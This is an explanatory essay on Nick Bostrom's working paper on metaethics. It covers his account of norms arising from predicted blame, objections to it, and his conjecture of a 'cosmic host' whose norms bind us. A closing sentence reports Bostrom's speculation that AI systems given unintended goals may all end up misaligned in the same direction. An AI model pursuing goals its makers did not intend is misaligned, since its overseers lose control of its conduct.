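# Bostrom's "Base Camp for Mt. Ethics": metaethics, cosmic norms and superintelligence

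## What is "Base Camp for Mt. Ethics", and how does it explain where morality comes from?

*Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022) is a working paper by Nick Bostrom in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on existential risk and on superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. He wrote the paper while directing the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He treats morality as the same kind of thing as law and custom, and traces it back to people's efforts to foresee one another's anger. He also conjectures that the most powerful agents in the cosmos may have norms of their own, and that these norms are relevant to us.

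The paper consists of 44 numbered notes under eight headings, followed by ten questions for future research. Many notes are only a sentence or two long, with sub-notes, and Bostrom cites no literature. The draft is version 0.9. Its whole abstract is "New theoretical ideas for a big expedition in metaethics", and Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* still lists the text as a working paper, next to a related one from 2024, "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host". In one of the closing questions, Bostrom asks how standard metaethical terminology would describe the view, so he had not settled that himself.

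Bostrom warns on his website against treating his papers as a full statement of his beliefs. He says that many of them examine one aspect of a problem or work out what follows from one set of assumptions, and that people who have read only some of them form false ideas of what he believes. He calls his overall views "far more nuanced, complex, and tentative". The warning covers his work in general, but it applies especially to "Base Camp for Mt. Ethics", which is a set of unfinished notes.

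### Realism, antirealism and extrapolation

Much of metaethics concerns a dispute between moral realists, who hold that moral facts exist objectively, and antirealists, who deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides antirealists into three groups. Noncognitivists think that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval and is neither true nor false. Error theorists think the sentence is meant to state a truth but fails because wrongness does not exist, much as atheists think claims about God fail because God does not exist. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on us, as a diamond's price does. A diamond is carbon whatever anyone believes, but it is worth $1000 only because people value it at that amount.

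In his first note, Bostrom doubts that the dispute between moral realists and antirealists divides the possibilities correctly. He suggests that someone who understood ethics perfectly might still be unable to say which side was right, or might find that the answer depended on small and rather arbitrary choices of definition. His own position, which identifies moral norms with slightly idealised patterns of praise and blame, is an example. It is realist if realism means only that some moral claims are true, which philosophers call minimal realism, but antirealist if realism also requires moral facts to be independent of our attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus on what "realism" means. It quotes the philosopher Crispin Wright, who thought that a person declaring herself a realist has "probably, for most philosophical audiences, accomplished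 little more than to clear her throat". Bostrom claims only that many of the traditional debates may be badly framed, and some disagreements remain whatever definitions we choose. Noncognitivists and error theorists, for example, disagree about how moral language works.

The idea of idealising what people want or judge appeared earlier in writing on artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent machine should do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. In his simplest case, a man asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky called such an extrapolation short when the man would readily agree once somebody explained it, and long when his present self would find the result incomprehensible. Bostrom also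 writes of extrapolation and distance, but applies them to a community's moral reactions and does not mention Yudkowsky.

### Morality, law and custom

Bostrom sees no sharp line between morality, law and custom, and distinguishes them mainly by how people enforce them. Someone who slurps soup at a formal dinner meets disdain and feels embarrassed on noticing it, while someone who cheats a friend meets anger and indignation and feels remorse. Typically, law has a written code and formal institutions, whereas morality has no agreed text and relies on informal institutions and everyone's sentiments. Bostrom concludes that a perfect and comprehensive legal system would leave little or no need for morality, and technology may bring such a system closer. He also wonders, without answering, whether people in countries with good courts and strong states moralise less than people elsewhere.

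An early version of this idea appears in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon describes justice as a human invention that lets people live in peace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, moral facts on such a view are no more mysterious than facts about what is legal or polite. The standard difficulty, which the entry also describes, is that a convention seems to give us a reason to obey only if it is just, reasonable or otherwise good, and that suggests a standard which no convention made. For example, people condemn and repeal laws on moral grounds, but few would accept that a parliament could stop cruelty from being wrong by changing the law.

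A related charge is that Bostrom confuses two senses of "morality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense, meaning a code that some group or person actually puts forward, from a normative sense, meaning the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. An anthropologist can report a descriptive morality without feeling bound by any of it, but accepting an account of normative morality commits a person to regarding some conduct as immoral, perhaps including conduct that tempts her.

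Bostrom anticipates the objection that he blurs the distinction between law and morality. He replies that he knows the distinction, and that his approach may seem to blur it because he does not assume it at the start. He places a deeper layer beneath both, "abstract properties of arrangements that regulate conduct", and thinks law and morality stand in roughly the same relation to it. On a friendly reading, this layer could supply the standard that the critic of conventions asks for. People who call a statute unjust or a moral code cruel would then be comparing it with what such arrangements can do at their best. But Bostrom does not name the properties or explain why they should bind anyone, so he has not yet answered David Hume's observation that facts never yield an "ought" without an evaluative premise. He has stated a method, and its worth depends on the account of moral truth he builds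 later.

### From anger to norms

"Base Camp for Mt. Ethics" explains where morality comes from in nine notes, with almost no examples. An invented fishing village where people lend each other nets can illustrate the explanation.

"Base Camp for Mt. Ethics" begins its explanation of morality with one person's mind. Suppose a woman returns a borrowed net with a hole in it, and the lender shouts at her. She builds an internal model to predict, before she acts, whether somebody would be angry if he found out. She uses the same model to judge when to be angry herself. The lender's friends may also take offence, so she learns to predict their reactions too.

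The villagers next reach an agreement, either explicitly or without anyone announcing it. Their norm, "mend what you borrow", includes a duty to punish offenders, which they do by gossiping about them and no longer lending to them. Bostrom adds that powerful and prestigious people have more say in the agreement, so the families with the most nets will get a rule that suits lenders. Because he bases norms on agreement but gives some people more influence over it, his account falls between Glaucon's and that of Thrasymachus, another speaker in the *Republic*, who held that justice is whatever serves the stronger.

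Villagers then dispute whether the net was already torn when she took it, or whether rot counts as damage. The parties argue from facts and logic, but they also recruit allies, because third parties are often unsure what happened. Some disputes are about the norm itself, and these occupy people whom Bostrom calls "moral philosophers" (his quotation marks). One villager puts the unwritten rule into words, and another works out whether it covers boats, or a net that someone grabs in a storm to save a drowning man. As long as they are working out what the existing norm implies, their work could in principle be pure inquiry. But argument and evidence are not enough for someone who wants to change the norm so that lenders pay for ordinary wear. He also needs a coalition strong enough to impose the change.

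Bostrom's most distinctive idea is norm invasion, which describes how such changes can spread. Part of a group adopts a norm, and its supporters extend it by blaming people who do not follow it. Suppose a few households on the north shore start adding new cord to the nets they borrow, so that they return them in better condition, and call neighbours who merely mend them stingy. They may appeal to norms everyone already accepts, such as gratitude. Bostrom thinks this is usually not enough, and that they must also create a new "blame field", a zone in which people can expect reproach. Each household then compares what it would lose by joining with what it would lose by holding out. A neighbour may join because lavish repairs make him look generous, whether or not the village benefits.

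A reformer could instead propose the change to everybody at once. He could cite the common good, but he would still have to convince people that they are better off supporting him than resisting.

Either way, a group can end up with a norm that works against its own interests, even if the interests of the powerful count for more. Villagers must now give a week's cord to borrow a net, so they stop borrowing, spare nets rot in sheds, and the catch falls. Bostrom says shortsightedness can also lead to such norms. "Help anyone in need!" may serve a small group well until its members start to read the rule literally, or meet many strangers, each of whom they could help with little effort. Norms about discussion can keep a group from correcting its mistakes. If villagers shame anyone who asks whether the new rule does more good than harm, no one will ask. Bostrom thinks almost every group has a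 norm like this about its enemies, which makes it suspect to say anything kind about them. He does not conclude that groups should discard their norms, and he adds that many alternatives that look better would be worse, even if switching were effortless.

An experiment supports part of this. In the usual public goods game, players can keep their money or put it into a common pot that the experimenter enlarges and shares out, so the group does best when everyone gives. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the game so that every dollar a player contributed returned only 80 cents to the group of four. Players gave an average of 0.7 units a round when they could not punish each other and 3.4 when they could. Those who could punish each earned 10.8 units less over the whole game. The researchers then showed people the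 instructions, asked them how appropriate different contributions were, and paid them for guessing the most common answer. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the only choice that wasted no money. Some people also saw a record of earlier rounds with punishment, and those who saw more punishment rated giving nothing as more inappropriate.

So people will fine each other into following a rule that makes them all poorer, as Bostrom's account allows. The experiment does not test norm invasion, since the players seem to have brought from ordinary life the idea that everyone should chip in, and they had equal power in the game. Abbink and colleagues also could not rule out that some players acted on private moral conviction rather than a shared norm. More broadly, *Human and nonhuman norms* reports considerable disagreement over whether people outside Western,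 industrialised societies, and outside the artificial setting of economic games, will pay to punish wrongs done to others. This matters less to Bostrom's account than it might, because the sanctions he names are gossip and exclusion, which demand little of the punisher.

The last step of the genealogy applies the same process within a single person. The woman in the village may come to care about improving nets for its own sake, and keep doing so after she moves to a town where nobody expects it. She may follow a norm she wrongly believes her neighbours hold, or one she knows is hers alone. Parts of her can bargain over a change of rule, as factions do in a group. Most people blend such commitments with their other wishes when they decide what to do. Bostrom suggests that in some moralistic people the inner authority has adopted a norm against blending, and the rest of the mind gets around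 it through hypocrisy, self-serving bias or weakness of will. He compares these people to organisations with rigid leaders, whose underlings hide information from them and pretend to obey their edicts while doing something more practical.

### Norms inside the mind

To avoid blame, a person has to predict how others will react to cases nobody has met before, which requires some model of the norms around her. Bostrom calls the format of such a model a "value representor" and gives four examples. A villager who mends nets might consider consequences, such as whether her repair leaves the village better supplied next season, but Bostrom objects that people can know only the most direct and immediate results. She might consider the type of act, such as whether it counts as lying or theft. Bostrom finds this more promising, though wider consequences sometimes matter too. She might also consider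 motives, such as whether she skimped out of meanness or because she had run out of cord. This helps, but true motives are hard to see and well-meaning people often do harm. Or she might ask what a paragon, such as the village's most admired net-mender, would do in her place.

Bostrom discusses the paragon at the greatest length. A paragon would do something in almost any situation, so a model of one nearly always gives an answer. Many theories that add up consequences give no answer if the universe is infinite, because no finite good deed changes an infinite total, and theories built on rules can fail to give one when the agent is unsure of the facts. In practice we trust some people to choose decently, so a model of this type can match what we want from a moral agent. Bostrom imagines a good person who takes special care of whoever is in front of her but resists people who try to exploit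 that habit. The drawback is that it may be hard to find out what the paragon would do unless she is alive and has time to answer questions.

Even so, Bostrom sees no reason why a model should use only one of these formats, though he thinks many schools of normative ethics pick one and declare it correct. He also thinks that judging acts, persons, institutions and practices can all have a point, provided that praise or blame might influence how they, or others dealing with them, behave. This is clearly sensible if the job is to predict a community's reactions, since a forecaster can use whatever helps. A utilitarian would object that her theory is about which acts are right, and that a community can be entirely wrong about that. Bostrom's tolerance therefore persuades only readers who already accept that moral norms consist in somewhat tidied patterns of reaction.

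He then distinguishes two ways human brains might carry such models. One is a state-action value function, a term from reinforcement learning for a function that assigns a value to taking a given action in a given situation. The other is an abstract model of moral considerations. The two can give different results when a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a fat man off a footbridge into its path. The value function quickly assigns a very low value to pushing him, while the abstract model may or may not support it. Bostrom conjectures that we use the quick valuations mainly to guide our behaviour and predict other people, and the abstract model mainly to argue with them.

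Neuroscience offers some support for the split. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes a "model-free" system that scores actions by their past results and a "model-based" one that searches through a tree of possible outcomes. Children learn that pushing people is bad from punishment, other people's distress and instruction, so pushing acquires a negative score. Flipping a switch has no such history. This would help explain why people object less to dropping the man through a trapdoor than to shoving him, although the same number die. Crockett adds a third system, a reflex to avoid predicted harm, and proposes that all three "vote" on the choice, so the model-based system helps decide what a person does. Her account therefore doesn't support Bostrom's suggestion that abstract moral thinking exists mainly for debate.

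A model of other people's anger would give a person prudent reasons to behave, but many people behave well even when nobody is looking. Bostrom explains this by "intrinsification", in which something that begins as a reliable enough sign of later reward may in time become valuable to a person for its own sake. He thinks this also happens outside morality, and that particular human emotions and biases help it along in the moral case. A community may even demand it, thinking worse of someone who keeps the rules only from fear and wanting him to act from duty or because he cares about the people the rules protect. Bostrom gives no reason for this demand, but a plausible one is that people who care about their neighbours need less watching.

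If predicting norms and caring about them are separate capacities, one could fail without the other. Bostrom suggests that psychopaths might predict moral reactions more or less normally but lack the internal motivation, while some autistic people might have the motivation but struggle with parts of the prediction. Utilitarians might find their theory attractive because their quick values are relatively weak, so they rely more on abstract theory. He offers no evidence for any of these ideas, and presents the one about utilitarians as speculation. Crockett does report one finding that fits the idea about utilitarians: patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that seems to help combine the two kinds of valuation, object less than other people do to pushing the man. But this finding doesn't establish anything about healthy people who came to utilitarianism by argument.

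## What makes a moral claim true on this account, and does it let the powerful decide?

If moral norms grow out of people's efforts to predict one another's anger, then a claim like "it is wrong to return a torn net" could be true because of facts about that anger. Bostrom identifies a society's moral norms with the rules that would describe its members' reactions if we idealised those reactions slightly. He thinks these norms can differ from the rules people would recite, because people can be mistaken about what they believe or express it badly. They can also differ from the pattern of whom people actually condemn, because some condemnation rests on error.

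Suppose the fishing village has 100 adults, and 80 of them condemn a man for fishing at night with a lamp. Fifty of the 80 object only because they falsely believe that lamps scare fish out of the bay for weeks. If somebody corrected them, only 30 villagers would still condemn him. The village therefore has no clear norm against night fishing, although most villagers would say it has one. If only ten had relied on the false belief, 70 would still condemn him and the norm would probably survive. Bostrom doesn't specify how many people must still condemn an act for a norm to exist, or whether powerful people's reactions count for more at this stage, as they do when a norm is forming.

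Bostrom compares this to grammar but does not elaborate. He probably means that a grammar has to describe a language people speak, even though it ignores their slips, unfinished sentences and mistaken accounts of the rules they follow. For example, a linguist would disregard a speaker's claim that sentences should never end with a preposition if the speaker regularly ends them with one.

The extrapolation distance is how far we idealise reactions before reading a norm off them. Bostrom gives two reasons for keeping it short but above zero. First, a slightly tidied pattern of reactions is simpler than the actual pattern, so it is easier to use for prediction. Second, an accused person can often defend himself by pointing out a factual error or an inconsistency, which may change his accusers' minds, but he cannot make them reflect for a million years with far greater intelligence and complete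 knowledge of the facts. If they would forgive him only after such reflection, Bostrom writes, "you still get a bucket of filth poured over your head".

Because a person's conscience follows the idealised norm, she may feel obliged to do something she expects will make her unpopular. Bostrom thinks this is rare, and probably a good thing too.

### Dissenters and rival communities

Bostrom's first hard case is a religious community in which nearly everyone believes that God commands certain norms. Its members then have strong reasons to adopt those norms, and moral judgement has a clear pattern to follow. A critic might ask whether this belief is itself an error that idealisation should remove. Bostrom does not discuss this, but he limits his example of correction to straightforward errors of empirical fact.

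He then imagines a woman called Dissenter, whose faith differs from her community's. For example, the community might condemn lending at interest, while she reads the same scripture as allowing it. If the community would keep its view after slight idealisation, she is morally mistaken, whether or not anyone can persuade her. If it would come to accept her theology and reinterpret its norms to match, the community is mistaken. If it would split into two roughly equal factions that disagree fundamentally, there may be no fact about who is right. Bostrom also leaves room for her to be right by the standard of a "higher morality" above any human community, even if her community would never agree.

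Disagreement between cultures raises the same problem on a larger scale. Bostrom treats it as evidence, though not proof, of a deeper disagreement that would remain after slight idealisation. He thinks objective morality may face a bigger problem where people's actual moral behaviour is incoherent or missing.

Bostrom's example is a community of blue people whose norm is "Favor blue people!" and a community of green people whose norm is "Favor green people!". Both norms can be correct, each in its own community, much as professions have special ethical rules. But if the blues hold that everybody, greens included, ought to favour only blues, and the greens hold that everybody ought to favour only greens, their claims seem to contradict each other.

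Bostrom offers two ways to describe the conflict. If the groups are fairly separate, the blues can say that both claims are true, but that the greens' claim uses a different concept, "ought*", which matters mainly to anthropologists. If the groups are similar and deal with each other often, he recommends treating the dispute as a single factual disagreement. A view is then correct if it would prevail under slightly idealised conditions, and if neither would prevail, both are wrong. He also thinks the groups should work out shared norms, at least for their dealings with each other, which would probably take some compromise.

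This is sensible advice for neighbours, but oddly, it makes whether two communities contradict each other depend partly on how inconvenient it would be to give their words different meanings. A new trade route between them could turn two compatible truths into contradictory claims, at most one of which is true. For some cases, Bostrom adds a further test: if the function of morality is broadly to make social life more harmonious and efficient, a supposed norm that does not come close to serving that function may be false, or not a moral norm at all. The test cannot decide between the blues and the greens, because their norms mirror each other.

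Bostrom lists three ways his account differs from some contractarian theories, which its emphasis on compromise may bring to mind. First, contractarians often start from individuals, whereas he thinks a person also has parts that need coordinating, so morality may apply within a single person. Second, institutions, cultural tendencies, networks and AI systems can also help shape norms. Third, he describes a continuing negotiation rather than one real or imagined deal that settles morality for good. Influence rises and falls during this negotiation, and its procedures may themselves be subject to moral limits.

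### How philosophers would classify the view

Bostrom leaves open how to classify his view, but it is fairly close to response-dependent accounts, which explain moral properties by the reactions that acts would provoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* gives their general form: an action has a moral property if and only if a subject S would have response R to it in circumstances C. Bostrom's view roughly fits if S is the members of a society, R is blame, and C is a state in which their plain mistakes have been corrected. One difference is that he idealises a whole pattern of reactions and derives rules from it, whereas the formula applies to one act at a time.

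Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, discusses a view close to Bostrom's, on which an act is wrong if the agent's own society would disapprove of it under partly idealised conditions. He counts this view as truly response-dependent as long as the idealisation is only partial, because wrongness then still varies with people's actual dispositions. Bostrom's view is also a form of relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* associates with the thesis that moral truth or justification is relative to some group of persons. His view is realist only on a minimal definition, close to the one that *Response-Dependent Realism* calls "modest".

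The draft has no bibliography, so any comparison with particular philosophers is a reconstruction. Gilbert Harman, the most prominent relativist of recent decades, assumed in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978) that a moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or would accept it if not for ignorance of the facts, faulty reasoning or some nonmoral mental defect. He thought some professional criminals kill for gain without any of these failings, so the usual prohibition on killing does not apply to them. Bostrom idealises the community that judges the agent rather than the agent himself. On his account the prohibition does apply to these criminals, because the people around them would still condemn the killing after slight idealisation.

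David Copp also makes wrongness relative to a society. In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, he holds that moral truths follow from the code that would best enable a society to meet its needs and further its nonmoral values. If a society's members firmly condemn birth control but a code permitting it would better serve those needs and values, they are mistaken on Copp's view. On Bostrom's account, they are mistaken only if a slight correction would change their reactions.

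Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory is at the far end of the scale of extrapolation distance. On this kind of theory, an act is right if an observer who knows everything would approve of it. The same observer's approval is the standard for everyone, so communities that disagree about what is right really do contradict each other, as *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues.

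*On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006) discusses an objection that resembles Bostrom's case for short distances. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, interpreting Hume, argued that nobody can anticipate an ideal observer's reactions, so those reactions give us no common standard to coordinate around. Kawall replies that a theory of what makes acts right need not also tell us how to decide, and that we can often predict the observer's verdict anyway, for example that it would condemn torture. His reply exposes a gap in Bostrom's argument, which shows that a short distance is useful to somebody who wants to avoid blame, but not that the same distance determines which moral claims are true. Bostrom could answer that moral words get their meaning from the practice of accusing people and hearing their defence. His theory would then depend on a claim about language, which also matters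 to his defence against the charge of siding with the strong.

### Might makes right

Bostrom himself raises the objection that if norms determine moral truth and the powerful have more influence over norms, his view may resemble Thucydides' line that the strong do whatever is in their power and "the weak suffer what they must". He replies that norms protecting the weak may have arisen anyway, such as a duty to help people in need or a rule that everybody's welfare counts equally. An elite faction might have conceded such a norm to win popular support against its rivals, or people with altruistic inclinations might have backed it. Those who care about the weak can also press for protective norms and spend their own resources to help them where no norm requires it. He also mentions a democratic norm that gives everyone an equal say, but admits that charisma and eloquence may be as unequally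 distributed as wealth.

These replies explain how a society with powerful people in it can still have decent norms, but they do not rule out a society whose norms leave the powerless unprotected and would survive slight idealisation. It seems to follow that if we had developed the norm "Might makes right", it would have been morally permissible to treat people without friends or allies however we wanted.

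Bostrom answers that this conditional claim may be false, because "morally wrong" may be a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. "Water" is the usual example, and Vallentyne applies it to ethics. We picked out water as the stuff in our rivers, and that stuff is H2O. If the rivers had carried some other liquid, it would not have been water in our sense. Similarly, our practices of praise and blame may have attached "wrong" to certain features of acts, such as cruelty to the defenceless. Cruelty in the might-makes-right world would then still be wrong in our sense, even if people there said something true in saying "Might makes right", because they would mean something else by those words.

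Vallentyne thinks this move makes the theory a form of objectivism, because once reactions have fixed what "wrong" refers to, wrongness is just the features they picked out. That would fit poorly with Bostrom's picture of morality as a continuing negotiation, but Bostrom suggests only that communities may occasionally fix some of their moral terms in this way. David Lewis doubted that the move achieved much even for his own theory of value. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, quotes his remark that it seems mainly to "hinder the expression of our worry". People can still ask why the norms we happen to have should fix what "wrong" refers to.

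A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons makes the problem more serious. As the blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains, they start from the theory that "right" refers to whatever natural property of acts regulates our praise and blame. Suppose that on Earth this property is maximising happiness, and that on Twin Earth, a very similar planet, it is something else, such as respecting certain duties. An Earthling says it is right to break a promise to make more people happy, and a Twin Earthling says it is not. They seem to disagree, but the theory implies that each is speaking truly about a different property.

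Bostrom's rigid-designator reply has the same implication. When the people of the might-makes-right world approve of crushing the weak and we object, the reply implies that both statements are true and do not contradict each other. Philosophers dispute the strength and reach of the Moral Twin Earth argument, so it is unclear how far it damages his view. Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, argues that it fails. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* defends it against critics who accept that the two speakers do not really disagree. Sean Holland extended the argument to response-dependent theories, but *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* contends that his extension depends on targeting a "direct" response-dependent account. Bostrom could treat blues and greens as having a single dispute because they trade and quarrel with each other, but we have no such contact with the people of a merely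 possible world.

A better defence is that people can oppose each other without contradicting each other. Harman describes Charles Stevenson's view that two people who differ over abortion may disagree in attitude even if they do not disagree in belief. We could likewise resist the rulers of the might-makes-right world whatever their words meant. This helps make sense of the question Bostrom adds to his own reply: even if moral terms are not rigid, "what hinges on it?" Rigidity makes no difference to victims in another possible world, because the meaning of an English word neither protects them nor makes us care about them less. It matters more if our own society drifts towards "Might makes right" over a century. If "wrong" is rigid, we can say now that our descendants will be doing wrong, but if it follows whatever norms a society has, cruelty will have become permissible.

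### How slight is "slight"?

The rigid-designator reply assumes that our community has reasonably definite norms, but what those norms are depends on how much we correct people's views. In the night-fishing case, 30 of the 100 villagers still condemn the man once everyone knows the facts. Suppose that 25 of the other 70 already condemn anyone who takes more than a fair share by day. If pressed to be consistent, they would condemn the night fisherman too, making 55 critics, which may be enough for a norm. Bostrom mentions both factual errors and inconsistencies as things an accused person might point out, but does not say how much correction still counts as slight.

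Some vagueness is tolerable. Vallentyne accepts that some acts may be neither permissible nor impermissible when the relevant people would react differently, and he thinks this does little harm unless there are too many such acts. Bostrom's remark about defending oneself also suggests counting only the corrections that an accused person could realistically bring about. But a rich man with eloquent friends can bring about more of them than a servant can. The test would have to refer to an average defendant, or it would give the powerful a second advantage in addition to their influence on the norms themselves.

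A longer distance would not guarantee agreement either. Koons argues that upbringing and earlier moral commitments shape people's reactions, so someone committed to animal rights and someone who eats meat may know all the same facts and still react differently to painless killing. He calls the opposite assumption "the myth of the innocent disposition".

Short distances create a difficulty for reformers. An early opponent of slavery might live in a society that would still approve of it after every modest correction. On Bostrom's account, she seems to be mistaken until enough people are close to agreeing with her. Thompson (2006), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, states the ordinary view that slavery was immoral even when many people thought it permissible, and would still be immoral if everyone came to accept it.

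The best reply is that such cases may be rarer than they look. Societies that kept slaves often condemned cruelty and theft in other settings, and defended slavery with false claims about the people they enslaved. A reformer could then be in Dissenter's position, appealing to norms that her opponents already hold. Enslaved people also blame their masters, and if their reactions are counted, there might be no settled approval at all. But Bostrom does not say whose reactions make up the pattern, and a society could be consistent and well informed in its cruelty. On his account, we could then condemn the slaveholders only by appealing to higher morality or by using a rigid term in our own language. The reformer could not use that term, because she did not speak our language.

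### From blame to "ought"

Even perfectly predicting what people will be blamed for seems to leave open whether anyone should care about the blame, except out of prudence. Bostrom explains what causes people to value moral conduct for its own sake, but this doesn't show that they are justified in valuing it. Koons cites Christine Korsgaard, who imagined people with moral instincts strong enough to make them miserable if they disobeyed. A theory of those instincts might explain everything these people did, but if they thought the instincts had no legitimate claim on them, they would get rid of the instincts if they could.

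Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, argues that moral requirements, unlike those of etiquette, are requirements of reason. People who care about etiquette may avoid someone who ignores it, but Smith doubts they really think that person has made a mistake. He thinks a malicious person is failing to respond to good reasons. If Smith is right, Bostrom has described something closer to etiquette, except that people enforce it more angrily. This may not trouble a philosopher who sees no sharp line between morality and custom.

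Copp offers the most useful reply, which is that morality has authority because societies need shared rules for their members to live together and flourish. He treats whether it is rational to be moral as a separate question. Bostrom could borrow this answer, since he too suggests that morality may serve to make social life go better. But he also holds that groups adopt norms that harm them. Those norms have no authority on Copp's account, so Bostrom would have to either deny that they are part of morality or accept that some true moral claims give people no good reason to obey.

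### Pleasure, suffering and the limits of arbitrariness

Bostrom's notes on hedonism, the idea that pleasure and suffering are closely connected with value, suggest a limit on what a society could moralise about. If norms depend on reactions that could have been different, a society might otherwise seem able to moralise about anything. Lewis, in a passage Koons discusses, imagined people disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else". Bostrom wants to explain why it is so hard to deny that one's own suffering is bad, without treating that as a basic moral axiom.

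Bostrom compares the mind to a tribe and the conscious self to its village elder. Members bring the elder proposals and requests for resources, and he coordinates plans and deals with other tribes. He has no physical strength and can overrule a faction only because the others trust him. He may have enough trust to survive some unpopular decisions, but if he keeps making them, the tribe will depose him or force him to change.

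The pressure reaches the elder as positive and negative reinforcement, which we experience as pleasure and suffering. In the simplest version, Bostrom treats the self as a policy that an outer learning process has produced. It can accept low rewards now for higher ones later, as a student does when studying for an exam. If the later rewards never arrive, the process adjusts the policy or eliminates it. Bostrom notes that innate drives complicate this and changes in blood sugar or hormones can quickly alter how much control the self has. Even so, most selves will learn to give weight to pleasure and suffering.

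Selves of this kind then make the norms. Human beings are very important participants in human communities and run most of the others, such as organisations, so the norms of these communities will tend to accommodate the human need to avoid suffering. A community that valued seasickness above all else would have to overcome each new generation's aversion to nausea. Petty sleaze might last longer as a value, since many people enjoy it.

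The limit is loose. A society's norms may appear to ignore suffering only because its theorists have described them badly. The norms may protect something that usually goes with well-being, such as personal freedom, and leave people to avoid misery on their own. Or people may support a harsh norm because praising it makes them look noble, and end up with what Bostrom calls "moral norms that stink". He thinks a wide gap between such norms and what people find rewarding stores up "potential energy" that a moral entrepreneur may find a way to release, and people would probably call the result moral progress.

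This mechanism works best for those who can make their discomfort felt. Bostrom's example of strong potential energy is a desire shared by many powerful people. An animal, or a person with no influence over the norms, can suffer without putting pressure on anyone. Bostrom thinks their well-being may still come to count, because people generalise from their own case, adopt a norm that applies to everyone, or feel weak compassion for many kinds of creature. Some of that compassion may exist because it makes a good impression.

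## What is the cosmic host, and why would its norms matter to us?

In the account so far, a society's moral norms come from its own members. But the fishing village also belongs to a kingdom, and the kingdom to humanity, and these larger communities can have norms of their own. Bostrom conjectures that morality is hierarchical for this reason. He means a hierarchy of communities, not the more familiar kind in which a general principle like "do no harm" stands above detailed rules about nets. He adds that the layers would not be neat, because communities overlap.

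Bostrom places the cosmic host at the top. It is the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence, including any universes besides our own. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, a divine being or beings, or whoever is running our world if it is a computer simulation. If the host upholds norms, those norms could supply the "higher morality" by which Dissenter might be right even though her community would never agree with her.

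Bostrom kept the extrapolation distance short for human societies. The host probably has superintelligence, so it could work out where very long reflection leads, and its norms may lie at a much longer distance than ours. But the distance may be shorter when measured from where the host's own members stand, because they may already have done the reflecting and changed their conduct to match. Suppose complete reflection takes 1,000 steps. A human society has taken ten, and its norms are what its members would accept after twelve, so the distance is two. The host has taken all 1,000, so its norms are 990 steps from where the human society stands but zero steps from what its own members already think and do.

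### Does a cosmic host exist?

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that a host probably exists, because there are several ways one could exist and any one of them would be enough. For example, if we live in a simulation, there is at least one simulator. He gives this a significant probability because of his earlier simulation argument, which starts from the idea that an advanced civilisation could run so many simulated histories that most people with experiences like ours would be simulated.

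The universe may also be very large. If space is flat or open, roughly uniform and simply connected (loosely, it does not loop back on itself), the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Even a finite universe could be big enough to make many of them likely. But Bostrom thinks the part we can observe is arguably not likely to contain any others.

Some theories of cosmic inflation imply a multiverse with a vast number of other universes, and string theory seems to allow for many kinds of universe. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, is harder to assess. Bostrom imagines a quantum coin flip that decides whether a simulator arises. Suppose the simulator would run 999 copies of our history. If only one outcome happens, the chance that we live in a simulation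 is just under 50 per cent. If both happen, in branches of equal weight, 999 of the 1,001 histories are simulated, so the chance is about 99.8 per cent. But the expected number of simulated histories, weighted by branch, is 499.5 either way, so Bostrom thinks the difference may have no immediate practical importance for someone who takes a purely impersonal view.

He also mentions the self-indication assumption, the disputed principle that our own existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers. It would favour large universes, and therefore the existence of a cosmic host.

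The remaining possibilities are supernatural beings and superintelligences that humans will create. Bostrom points out that much of our lives may take place after we create a superintelligence, which could then treat us according to what we did earlier. Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024) suggests that a future superintelligence could be present even now by acting on the past through loops in time, but the definition of a host does not require this.

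Most of these grounds support only the claim that very powerful beings exist somewhere, perhaps where we could never reach them. Bostrom allows that these beings might be at war or indifferent to each other, so he needs a separate argument that they share norms.

### How a host could come to share norms

Bostrom lists five ways this could happen. Some civilisations may eventually meet, and could then develop norms much as villagers do. A civilisation might also care about the disapproval of others that will never observe it, since they can condemn a type of act without knowing about each instance. A supernatural level of reality, or one above all simulations, might control or coordinate the levels below. Simulation could also connect civilisations through uncertainty. Bostrom does not spell this out, but a civilisation unsure whether it is simulated may have reason to treat those it simulates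 as it would like any simulators of its own to treat it. Finally, civilisations that never interact might coordinate because they reason alike.

In the 2024 draft, Bostrom adds that advanced societies might drift towards the same values once they have AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves. He thinks it is even possible that almost all AI systems whose makers fail to give them the intended goals end up "misaligned" in the same direction. Members of the host who are fighting each other might still favour a common norm, as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

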